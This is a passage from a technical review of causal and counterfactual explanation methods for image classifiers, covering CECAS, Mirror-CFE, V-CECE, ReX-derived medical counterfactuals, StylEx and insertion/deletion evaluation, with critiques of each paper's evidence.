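On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photographs, CECAS changed the "smile" label in 97.9% of cases, compared with 90.0% for DiME and 77.5% for ACE, two earlier diffusion methods. Its edits were also slightly closer to the originals than ACE's, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.033 against 0.035. LPIPS compares how a trained network responds to two images, and it matches people's sense of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel measures. For age, CECAS changed 96.2% of labels and ACE 63.5%, but ACE's edits were marginally closer to the originals.

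It is less clear whether CECAS explains the classifier. When Qiao and colleagues raised α, the share of changed labels fell steadily, and they conclude that many of the changes at low α came from spurious shortcuts. An auditor would want to find those shortcuts, but if the hospital's classifier responds only to the mark in the corner and CECAS classes that mark as spurious, the penalty discourages the only edit that would reveal the problem.

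In one of Qiao and colleagues' examples, ACE made some women look "old" by adding dark patches to their chins. The researchers attribute the patches to the link between beards and age among the men in the data, and treat them as a defect. But if the classifier really uses dark chins to predict age, the patches are a correct explanation that exposes a serious flaw in it. Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious features, but consider edits to them neither meaningful nor actionable. That makes sense for someone who wants to learn about ageing, but for someone who wants to learn about the classifier, it confuses causes of the output with causes in the world.

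The method's assumptions are also in tension with step 2. Qiao and colleagues assume that C determines the true label and that S is independent of C. If so, S is also independent of the label, and the auxiliary classifier in that step could do no better than chance. Shortcuts such as the hospital's mark are a problem because they are correlated with the real causes.

### Mirror-CFE: crossing the boundary in the classifier's own features

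Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Looking in the Mirror* that most counterfactual generators ignore the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, first computes where the counterfactual should be in the classifier's feature space, then generates the image.

The CNNs they explain reduce each of the last feature maps to its average. This gives a list of numbers z, and each class score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The lead of the new class over the old one is therefore m(z) = w · z + b, where w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. The boundary, where m(z) = 0, is flat, and Mirror-CFE treats it as a mirror. It moves z straight towards and through the mirror:

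z_k = z − 2k · m(z) · w / ‖w‖²

At k = 0 this is the original, at k = 0.5 it lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the reflection. The lead at each step is (1 − 2k) · m(z). If the old class is ahead by 2 in a classifier with two classes, the probability of the new class rises from 0.12 at k = 0 to 0.50 on the boundary, 0.60 at k = 0.6 and 0.88 at the reflection. (The formula printed in the paper divides by ‖w‖ only once, which is right only when ‖w‖ = 1.)

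A second network then turns z_k into an image. The classifier stays fixed, and training rewards the second network for images that look real, that the classifier maps back to z_k, and that keep roughly the right distances from real images of both classes. For larger pictures, z alone contained too little detail and the results were blurry, so Chowdhury and colleagues also passed on features from earlier layers and restricted the changes to regions that a class activation map highlights. The earlier *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) similarly alters filters in the last convolutional layer and uses a decoder to redraw the image from them.

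The gradual transition is the most attractive part. In one case, the classifier had mistaken a checked coat for a shirt. As k increased, the checks disappeared and the label changed to "coat", which suggests that the pattern caused the error.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested for adversarial edits by blurring each counterfactual, which should destroy invisible patterns, and checking whether it kept the new label. On handwritten digits, 99% of Mirror-CFE's images kept it, compared with 79% for C3LT, the closest rival. But the test seems too easy to pass. For both clothes and blood cells, 99% of the images just past the boundary passed, even though Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of the examples they show of such images as adversarial. In those examples, the edits became clearly visible only further from the boundary.

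The same experiment shows why distance is a poor measure on its own. On the digits, two older methods, REVISE and CEM, each scored best on one measure of closeness, but only 2% and 3% of their images, respectively, received the new label. Many of the images were probably close to the originals because they hadn't changed enough. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect adversarial examples, but an adversarial example would have changed the label.

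Mirror-CFE needs no separate encoder, but it still uses a generator to draw the images. The generator trains against a discriminator, as in a GAN, and determines which image a given z produces. Since z leaves out a lot of detail, many images could fit it.

### V-CECE: adding and removing objects

CECAS and Mirror-CFE both need white-box access. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, need only the classifier's labels, and they edit whole objects with a diffusion model that they did not train. To change the label of a street scene from "stop" to "move", V-CECE takes these steps:

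1. It compares lists of the objects in each image and finds the most similar scene that the classifier labels "move".
2. It works out the cheapest way to turn one list into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing objects. The cost of replacing one object with another is the distance between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.
3. It puts the edits in order, using a general-purpose AI model that can see the image, or a score for how often each edit appears across the dataset, or both.
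4. It outlines the region for the next edit and has Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, repaint it.
5. It runs the classifier, and repeats step 4 until the label changes or the edits run out.

Spanos and colleagues call the list of edits provably minimal and say that making all of them is guaranteed to change the label. The guarantee holds only for the lists, because the second list describes a real photograph with the other label. The repainted image may differ from that photograph in everything the list leaves out. For the CNN DenseNet, V-CECE changed the label in only 85–89% of cases.

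Volunteers also looked at the sequences of edits and marked the point at which they would have changed the label themselves:

| Classifier | Edits before its label changed | Edits before people would change it | Images that looked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |

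In one scene, a car blocked the road. Removing it was enough to change the answer to "move" for people and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. DenseNet, a CNN, returned "move" only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues conclude that CNNs do not classify such scenes by the concepts people use.

The generator makes this hard to establish because every edit can leave visible faults. DenseNet may have returned "stop" after the car disappeared because of something odd in the repainted road, and it may have changed its label later because faults had accumulated. The paper's text gives 59.7% as the share of DenseNet's images that looked wrong, but the table gives it as the share that looked right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped plan where the edits should go, so it was both a classifier under test and part of the explainer.

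The paper's other experiment doesn't show the same gap. On indoor and outdoor scenes from Visual Genome, the CNN ResNet18 needed about 2.5 edits, slightly fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.7 to 3.0. The difference on street scenes may therefore depend on the task or the particular networks. Spanos and colleagues also acknowledge that their survey was small.

### Does the generator explain the classifier?

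Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues reject generators altogether in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026). They object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. When a generated scan differs from the original, the difference may come from the classifier's decision boundary, from what the generator learned about normal scans, or from a flaw in the search.

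Several groups that use generators have raised similar worries. Spanos and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion might add a blob that looks like a bus, leading people to conclude that the classifier responds to buses. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) avoids generating images partly because of such biases. Some methods involve a third network. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) steers its diffusion model with a second, more robust classifier, because the gradients of the classifier under study could lead to meaningless changes.

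If the classifier returns "pneumonia" for an edited scan, that is still a fact about the classifier, no matter who or what edited the scan. But the generator obscures which part of the edit was responsible. A generator that adds the mark along with signs of pneumonia could lead a doctor to blame the wrong change, as could the one that adds the mark and the blur together.

She could check by undoing the changes separately. If the network still predicts "pneumonia" when she erases the new mark, but not when she restores the lungs, the mark was incidental. She would also need to undo changes together, because one change can act as a back-up for another, as with pixels and filters. This works when the changes are few and separate, but it is much harder when the generator has subtly redrawn the whole scan.

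### Borrowing pixel values from a diseased image

Kelly and colleagues instead build the edit from explanations that ReX has already found. They start with a reference set of images that the classifier labels positive ("tumour", for example) and use ReX to find a sufficient or complete explanation for each one. To change the label of a negative image x, the program then does the following:

1. It finds the positive image p′ that is closest to x in Euclidean distance.
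2. It takes the values of the pixels in p′'s explanation, removes duplicates and sorts them.
3. It places a small rectangle on x at the centre of that explanation. A doctor could also choose the place.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier.
5. If the label stays the same, it takes larger steps, up to a limit on the total distance, and then tries larger rectangles.
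6. When the label changes, it smooths the edges of the edit and returns the image.

For example, if a pixel has the value 90 and the list is 140, 150 and 160, the pixel first moves towards 140 and then further along the list. The program has no random steps and needs no training. It needs only labels from the classifier, so it suits an outsider who has a reference set. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) had already offered control over the location by confining a generator's edits to a chosen region.

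Kelly and colleagues say that every change can be traced to evidence the classifier used, but this is true only of the pixel values, not their arrangement. ReX showed that the pixels were sufficient in their original positions, on a plain background. The new method transfers only a list of brightness values to different tissue, so the causal theory no longer guarantees anything about the result. The method is still a direct experiment on the classifier, which is valuable in itself. However, the published algorithm doesn't run the classifier again after smoothing the edit, which could undermine the experiment because smoothing could restore the old label.

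### Results on brain scans and skin images

Kelly and colleagues tested their method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The classifiers, both existing CNNs, had labelled all of these images negative, rightly or wrongly. The researchers compared their method with GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. They also tried pasting the explanation from the nearest positive image onto the original.

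An edit counted as successful only if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. The version with complete explanations did best at short distances. It succeeded in 85% of cases within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 on the MRI slices, and in 67% within 0.48 on the skin images. The 0.48 limit is generous compared with the average distances of about 0.03 to 0.05 for CECAS's edited faces, although scores for such different images are only roughly comparable.

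At larger distances on the skin images, the GAN, the diffusion model and the pasted complete explanations all succeeded more often than Kelly and colleagues' method. They argue that these successes are less useful because the images changed so much. In their examples, pasting replaced the whole lesion, and the diffusion model sometimes produced what looked like a different patient's skin. This is a fair point, but their method also found no edit for a number of images that the other methods could change.

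The GAN did badly on the MRI slices. It changed the label for most of them, but by Euclidean and Manhattan distance, every edited slice was further from its original than 99% of pairs of images in the dataset are from each other. The edited slices also closely resembled one another, which suggests that the GAN had learned one pattern that the classifier labels "tumour" and applied it to nearly everything. A doctor would learn little from such images. But Kelly and colleagues trained both rival generators with default settings and on small collections of medical images, so the results are weaker evidence against generators in general than against these two under these conditions.

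How well a method scores also depends on the measure. Kelly and colleagues' program makes small, local edits and stops as soon as the label changes, so a test that rewards short distances favors it. They did not measure realism, and they don't report blurring the edited images or running them through another network to check for adversarial edits.

The evaluation also lacks a simpler comparison, such as moving the same rectangle towards values from random pixels or just making it brighter. Many tumours look bright on the type of MRI used here, so a plain bright patch might change the label about as often. Without this comparison, it isn't clear how much the causal explanations contribute.

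### The case for realistic edits

Kelly and colleagues argue that realism is unnecessary for an audit, because an unrealistic change that turns "healthy" into "diseased" is the kind of flaw an auditor hopes to find. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), by contrast, makes realism a condition of faithfulness. The worry, as with masked images, is that unrealistic images are unlike the ones the classifier will actually receive. The paper also requires that realistic images very close to the counterfactual get the same new label, and that the edit cross the decision boundary at nearly a right angle.

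The best evidence on this comes from Bender and colleagues, who agree with Kelly and colleagues that an ugly edit that reveals what the classifier uses is better than a pretty one that doesn't. They nevertheless use a diffusion model in their own method, SCE. In one test, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it went with smiling, and trained a classifier on them. They then made counterfactuals with four diffusion methods and checked how many also changed the label in a copy of the classifier, trained to imitate it from a different random start. Finally, a simulated user who knew the truth used the counterfactuals to correct the training data:

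| Method | Labels changed | Changes that also worked on the copy | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.25% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

A generator kept DiME's and FastDiME's edits realistic, but most of them still exploited quirks of one network, so using a generator does not rule out adversarial edits. SCE did much better because it also searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer such quirks.

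The generator still helped SCE in a test with simple pictures of squares, where the classifier relied on the background. When Bender and colleagues removed it, the share of labels that SCE changed fell from 100% to 48.5%, and the share of those changes that also worked on the copy fell from 96% to 41%. The test is artificial, but it suggests that dropping the generator makes it easier to find edits that work only on one set of weights. Kelly and colleagues may avoid this by restricting edits to one region and to borrowed values, but they have not tested this.

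Realism alone is not evidence that an image explains a classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates realistic medical counterfactuals without using a classifier, so that a classifier's biases cannot affect the result. The images show how patients differ from healthy people in the data. They could help a doctor understand the disease, but they would look the same whether the hospital's program relied on lungs or on marks.

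### What doctors have and have not judged

Kelly and colleagues' method depends on its reference set. If the set contains few tumours of a certain type, the program has few suitable values to use, and the nearest positive image may be a poor match. They expect the method to need far less data than a generator, which is plausible because the method doesn't have to learn what a whole scan looks like. But they do not report how the results change with a smaller or less varied set.

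They also have not tested whether clinicians find the images useful, and leave that to future work. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), which produces realistic counterfactuals, did have radiologists assess its images, but only for whether they looked like healthy breasts. One radiologist with more than 35 years of experience judged 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which, and others rated a further 100 edited images. The researchers deliberately did not compare the classifier's predictions before and after the edits, because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned. A more relevant test for either kind of image would be whether doctors who have studied the counterfactuals can predict how the classifier will label the next scan.

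## On what kinds of images have these methods been tested?

Researchers mostly test explainers on public collections of non-medical images, but a doctor deciding whether to trust an explainer needs evidence from images like the ones she reads. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* (Hasić and Krivić, 2026) examined 130 papers from 2020 to 2025 and identified the 11 datasets used most often, all of them public. Researchers test causal methods on the same kind of collection. For example, they used ImageNet to test ReX, ConvAD, SUNY and C-RAG.

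| Images | Causal methods tried | Data | Networks | Who can obtain the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits and clothing | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' generator, Mirror-CFE | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Small CNNs | Anyone | Tests with numbers |
| Everyday photographs | ReX, ConvAD, SUNY, C-RAG | ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, CUB | ResNet, VGG, ConvNeXt and others | Anyone; for ImageNet, non-commercial researchers who register | Tests with numbers, more than for any other domain |
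| Faces | CaCE, Bjøru and colleagues' framework, CECAS | CelebA, CelebA-HQ | ResNet-50 and others | Non-commercial researchers | Tests with numbers |
| Brain scans | ReX, a 3D version of ReX, counterfactuals built from ReX's explanations | Slices from 110 tumour patients; ATLAS and IXI for strokes | ResNet-50; a 3D ResNet18 | Public | Tumours: tests with numbers. Strokes: a demonstration |
| Chest X-rays | StylEx | CXR-14, IND1 | Retrained versions of published classifiers | CXR-14 is public, IND1 is not | Experts' interpretations |
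| Eye images | StylEx | UK Biobank, EyePACS/LACDHS | Retrained versions of published classifiers | UK Biobank: approved researchers. EyePACS/LACDHS: no open download | Experts' interpretations, and a count of changed labels on retinal scans |
| Skin lesions | Counterfactuals built from ReX's explanations | ISIC | VGG with attention | Anyone | Tests with numbers |

### Five explainers on brain tumours

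Dogs are photographed in many positions and against many backgrounds, whereas brain scans all look much alike. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) suspected that explainers developed on photographs would work badly on such uniform images. They compared four black-box explainers (LIME, RISE, ReX and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of pixels) with the white-box method Grad-CAM.

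The classifier was an existing ResNet-50 that labels single MRI slices "tumour" or "no tumour", with a test accuracy of about 91%. The slices came from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, at five US institutions. A radiologist had outlined a tumour in 1,370 of the slices. Blake and colleagues left out the 118 in which the classifier missed the tumour. For the rest, they reduced each explainer's output to a set of pixels sufficient for the label "tumour" and compared this set with the outline. The 1,370 slices appear to be all those in the collection that show a tumour, so the classifier had probably trained on most of them.

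The main measure was the Dice coefficient, 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|), where X is the explanation and Y is the outline. It is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers also counted the separate areas in each explanation, which ideally has only one. They introduced a "penalised" Dice coefficient, which averages the ordinary one with a score for how close the centres are and a score for how similar the sizes are.

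| Explainer | Dice | Penalised Dice | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |

The ordinary Dice coefficient is more informative than the penalised one, because an explanation can miss the tumour completely and still get a better penalised score than ReX's average. For example, an explanation that doesn't overlap the tumour, but is the same size and has its centre a tenth of the maximum distance away, gets (0.9 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.63.

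LIME did badly largely because of how it divides the image. It split each scan into about 40 segments, which were generally larger than the relevant anatomical features and did not follow the anatomy. If a segment contains a little tumour and a lot of healthy tissue, LIME can only include or exclude the whole segment. By default, LIME also hides a segment by filling it with that segment's average value, which may change little in a uniform scan. Chockler and colleagues also note that LIME performs worse when its segments don't match the relevant features. But when a segment happened to follow the edge of a tumour, LIME sometimes traced an irregular shape better than the other tools. Blake and colleagues suggest that a segmentation program made for brains could help.

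RISE's random masks hid only about 10% of each scan, and 77% of the masked scans kept the label "tumour". Because so few labels changed, RISE gave high scores to much of the image. The masks also almost never covered the front of the head, so RISE often highlighted that area, which it had hardly tested.

These failures are partly due to the default settings, which Blake and colleagues used for everything except the number of masked images. They argue that a clinician would not know how to tune the tools. This is reasonable, but several of them also develop ReX, and a specialist could probably get better results from its rivals. Results also varied widely between scans, with standard deviations of 0.20 for ReX's Dice coefficient and 0.22 for Grad-CAM's. Blake, Chockler and colleagues call the two methods comparable in a later version of the study, *Explainable AI for the Classification of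 Brain MRIs* (2024).

The ranking seems to carry over from photographs to medical images. ReX, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE rank in the same order by Dice coefficient as they did by explanation size for ResNet50 on ImageNet. But the classifier sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, and an explainer that correctly highlights them gets a lower Dice coefficient because they lie outside the radiologist's outline.

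The scans also come from a single collection. Kelly and colleagues made their counterfactual images from scans of the same 110 patients, and apparently used the same ResNet-50, so their results add little evidence about other scanners, tumours or networks.

### Three-dimensional scans

A classifier that processes one slice at a time misses anything visible only in the whole brain. Classifiers for three-dimensional scans avoid this, but they are harder to explain because a volume has far more voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) than a slice has pixels. *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2018) describes an early approach that hides a cube of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels around each voxel in turn. Such a cube can straddle two types of tissue. The paper proposes hiding segments of the brain instead, which usually cuts the number of times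 the classifier must run by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

*3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) extends ReX to three-dimensional scans. Splitting a volume along all three axes would give eight parts and up to 256 combinations to test, so 3D ReX picks two axes at random for each split, which gives four parts. The rest of the search is much the same as in two dimensions.

The researchers trained a 3D version of ResNet18 on MRI scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, keeping 10% of the scans for testing. The network correctly classified 97% of the 124 test scans. Stroke is good for testing an explainer because the damage is often in one place, and the ATLAS collection includes outlines of it.

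However, ATLAS contains stroke patients and IXI contains healthy volunteers, so the label also shows which collection a scan came from. Navaratnarajah and colleagues aligned all the scans to the same template and removed the skulls from the images, but differences due to the scanners may remain. Part of the classifier's accuracy could come from these differences, much as the hospital's classifier could rely on the corner mark.

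The results with different masking values make this concern more serious. With a value of 0, the explanations overlapped the lesions or lay near them. With patches from a healthy person's scan, they lay in other parts of the brain, and with the average intensity of the stroke scans, 3D ReX produced nothing interpretable. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on a complex set of brain regions. The results would also fit a classifier that had partly learned to tell the two collections apart.

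3D ReX presents an explanation for only one patient, whose scan the classifier labelled "stroke" with a confidence of 0.98, and leaves a large numerical evaluation to future work. This example shows that the search can run on a whole brain, but not how often its explanations are right.

### Explaining "no tumour"

Most screening results are negative, and these are the hardest for ReX to explain because it returns an empty explanation whenever the classifier gives a blank scan the same label. Blake and colleagues left negative scans out of their comparison because they saw no clear definition of an explanation for such scans.

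Chockler and Halpern argue that the same causal definition can cover both "tumour" and "no tumour". An explanation of "no tumour" should make that label highly likely, and it should include at least one pixel from a minimal set of pixels whose values could be changed to produce "tumour". In practice, ranking the pixels is little help, because a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain and so all pixels matter equally. They note that a radiologist would instead point to the most suspicious region and say why it isn't a tumour.

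*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) used two methods to produce maps for images in which the model had found no nodule. Both methods highlighted the corners or border of the image, which the paper interprets as the model not concentrating on anything inside. The maps looked like this whether the model was right or had missed a nodule, so a doctor could not use them to tell whether it had missed one.

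Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) define "explanations of absence" in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*. They tested their black-box tool, nito, on several medical datasets with solid tumours. Nito uses the classifier and the dataset to compute a template in advance, then projects it onto each new scan. This makes it fast, but the template describes what the classifier generally responds to, so nito is less suited to showing why the classifier did not identify a particular shadow in a particular patient as a tumour.

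All three researchers also worked on the later paper about counterfactual images, in which Kelly and colleagues call masking-based explanations less insightful for negative results. A counterfactual image may be more useful to a doctor because, if a tiny edit is enough to change the result to "tumour", the negative result was fragile.

### StylEx on eyes and chest X-rays

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight predictions in three types of medical image:

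- **Photographs of the outer eye:** cataract, low haemoglobin, and high HbA1c (a sign of poorly controlled diabetes)
- **Photographs of the retina:** sex, smoking and high blood pressure
- **Chest X-rays:** abnormality and race

They used only classifiers that performed well, trained StylEx on the same images, and looked for features that often changed the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel that included an ophthalmologist, a radiologist, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each feature was and why it might matter. Some of the features were familiar to doctors, while others were clearly shortcuts:

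| Prediction | Feature that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| High blood pressure | Narrower small arteries in the retina | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Both are more common among women |
| High HbA1c | Thinner corneal arcus, a ring that usually grows with age | The screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older ones who remain are healthier |
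| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients |

The last row closely resembles the hypothetical hospital with its mobile X-ray machine. The paper's results section links darker, overexposed images to "abnormal", but its abstract and discussion link underexposed images to that label.

Lang and colleagues stress that they did not design the method to infer causality. They are clearly right about disease, since wearing eyeliner does not lower haemoglobin. But if the generator adds eyeliner to a photograph and changes nothing else, this does give causal evidence about the classifier's output.

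The panel's interpretations are hypotheses, and such explanations are easy to find after the fact. For example, higher collarbones made the race classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel connected collarbone position with portable X-rays, but expected these to be more common among Black patients, which would have the opposite effect. It then suggested that the mix of patients in the training data might explain the result. Testing this explanation would require different data or a retrained classifier.

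StylEx will probably not work on every type of medical image. Its generator works well on standardised images, but Lang and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly on skin photographs, where background, lighting and camera angle vary. StylEx also needs a lot of data and computing power, and the experts could not interpret some of the features it found. Other researchers have used diffusion models for retinal images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* suggests using the generated images to train doctors and educate patients.

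Of these experiments on images of brains, chests, eyes and skin, the panel came closest to a study with practitioners. Its doctors interpreted features for the researchers but did not use the explanations to make decisions about patients. Blake and colleagues planned to compare their scores with clinicians' judgements, and Kelly and colleagues also leave work with clinicians to future research. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that an explanation helps a doctor notice when the classifier is wrong.

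### Different networks need different amounts of the image

Even on the same photographs, an explainer's results depend on the network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports how many pixels 15 networks needed to keep their original label, according to ReX. The researchers used 1,000 images from ImageNet, half of them with known labels. The table gives the range of averages for the three networks of each type on that half:

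| Architecture | Type | Share of the image needed |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | CNN | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA | Transformer | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | Transformer | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet152 | CNN | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception | CNN | 23.0–25.0% |

ConvNeXt, a CNN whose design borrows from transformers, had pixel sets that resembled theirs in size and position, so the results do not divide neatly between CNNs and transformers. The Dice coefficient between its sets and those of the best ViT and EVA networks was about 0.3, compared with 0.16 for the best ResNet and Inception networks. For one photograph of a seashell, ResNet152 relied on a completely different area from the other networks.

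The researchers suggest that a small set may be a sign of overfitting, so it does not necessarily mean that a network has found the essential features of an object. A large set may mean that the network performs poorly on masked images. The networks also differed in size and training data, so architecture may not explain all of the difference between them. Set sizes can vary a lot even within one family. For example, the ResNet50 in the main ReX paper needed only 3.3% of an ImageNet photograph on average.

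After adjusting for differences between networks, the researchers found that wrong predictions required 2.6 percentage points more of the image than correct ones. They propose using the amount of the image required as a warning sign that a prediction may be wrong, but the difference is probably too small to reveal much about a single image.

The effect of network architecture is largely unknown for medical images. Blake and colleagues and Navaratnarajah and colleagues each tested one network, and Kelly and colleagues tested one per dataset. ReX might not keep its lead on brain slices if the hospital replaced its ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt.

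## How can anyone tell whether a causal explanation is right?

Comparing explainers requires telling a good explanation from a bad one, which is difficult because nobody knows in advance what the classifier used. A heat map that highlights the corner of a scan looks the same whether the classifier relies on the corner or the explainer is wrong. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason explainers need their own tests.

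Some causal claims are easy to check. If ReX reports that a set of pixels on a grey background is enough to make the classifier output "pneumonia", running the classifier once on that image can confirm or refute the claim. But a doctor will probably also take the explanation to mean that the classifier relied on those pixels when it processed the untouched scan. Researchers have only indirect tests for this broader claim, and a wrong explanation can pass any of them.

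### Insertion and deletion curves

An insertion curve, like those used to test ReX, plots the classifier's confidence as a program restores pixels to a blank image, with the pixels ranked most important first. A deletion curve plots confidence as the program masks the full image's pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, confidence should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion.

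Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with a confidence of 0.6, and a map ranks the four quarters of the image:

| Share of the image restored or removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence during insertion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Confidence during deletion | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The area under a curve is its average height. For insertion, the averages over the four steps are 0.25, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.70, so the area is 0.625. Chockler and colleagues divide the area by the confidence on the full image to make scores comparable across images, so the insertion score is 0.625/0.6 = 1.04. The score exceeds 1 because the two best quarters together produce more confidence (0.9) than the whole image, so something in the other two counts against "dog". The deletion area is 0.15, so the deletion score is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25.

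Comparing different networks also requires an adjustment. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) normalises the curves because one network may simply report higher confidences than another.

Both curves depend on how the program hides pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier, a transformer rather than a CNN. When they hid patches with an extreme black value, the best method's deletion score was 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for removing patches in random order. When they made the network ignore the patches instead, the best score was 0.336 and the random one 0.512. The type of masking also changed which of the two leading methods came first. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that masking with fixed values makes all the methods look similar to random removal. Their figures support this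 for black but not for each image's darkest value, where Grad-CAM scored 0.323 and random removal 0.476.

Even a reliable curve covers only one class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion do not test whether a map shows why the classifier chose one label over a similar one. A ranking that puts a dog's whole head first could score well for "husky" without showing what separates a husky from a malamute. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more basic failure, in which an obviously wrong map called Fake-CAM can outscore the best real methods on existing measures. It also reports that insertion, deletion and two other removal tests often rank the same methods differently.

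### What does a high deletion score mean?

ReX did not have the best deletion scores, but Chockler and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against it, because a high deletion score can mean the classifier has several ways to reach the label. For the starfish with four separate explanations, ReX's map had an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, because the classifier stayed confident until most of the explanations were gone. For a photograph of a bison, where the map had a single peak, the deletion score was 0.1.

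The dog example helps show why this can happen. Removing the quarters from best to worst produces the same five images as restoring them from worst to best. A map's deletion score is therefore the insertion score of the same map with its ranking reversed, if both use the same masking value. It measures how well the low-ranked pixels support the classification without the high-ranked ones, and they can support it well when the image contains back-ups.

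Chockler and colleagues add that a map can get a low deletion score by being noisy. After one explanation has been deleted, the next pixels in the map's ranking are scattered almost at random, so deleting them breaks up the other explanations too. This fits their results for GradientShap, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it had the best deletion score, 0.10 against 0.34 for ReX, but its insertion score was only 0.65, against 1.11 for ReX, and its explanations covered 29% of the image.

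If they are right, a low deletion score is poor evidence that an explainer is good, and any measure that includes it has the same problem. SUNY's results, for example, are insertion scores minus deletion scores, so a map would lose points simply because the classifier has many back-ups. A high deletion score would also be useful to an auditor, as a hint to look for a second explanation before concluding that the classifier needs the first.

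Deletion can still be useful despite this argument. The back-ups are the same for every map of an image, so they alone cannot explain why one map scores worse than another. A map that ranks all four starfish explanations near the top should still score better than one that ranks only the first there. Chockler and colleagues illustrate their point with two photographs. A stronger test would count the separate explanations in many images and check whether deletion scores rise with that number.

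### Small explanations and human outlines

Chockler and colleagues prefer three other measures: insertion, the size of the explanation and its overlap with an outline drawn by a person. They value size because a large explanation may contain pixels that the classifier does not need, but this measure favours ReX, which is built to find small sets. The size and insertion results are also less independent than they seem, because both come from restoring pixels to a blank image in ranked order. Insertion tracks the classifier's confidence as the pixels are restored, while size depends on when the label returns.

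The smallest set of pixels is not necessarily the most accurate explanation either. The sets that were enough to produce the label "ibex" without including any of the animal would score well on size. Testing explanations on new backgrounds, as Chanchal and colleagues did, favours large ones instead.

Overlap with a human outline does not measure whether a causal explanation is right. An explainer can score poorly for correctly reporting what the classifier used, as with the eyeballs in the brain scans, and a program that outlines tumours can score well without ever running the classifier. Chockler and colleagues say that overlap corresponds to what people find acceptable, but they also agree in the same paper that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses even if it is not intuitive to people. These aims conflict whenever the classifier relies on something that people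 would not.

In an example of a malignant tumour from Poolpol and colleagues, all the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others, but over the whole test set Grad-CAM had one of the two best deletion scores. It scored 0.34, where lower is better, compared with 0.42 for HiResCAM, a variant designed to be more faithful.

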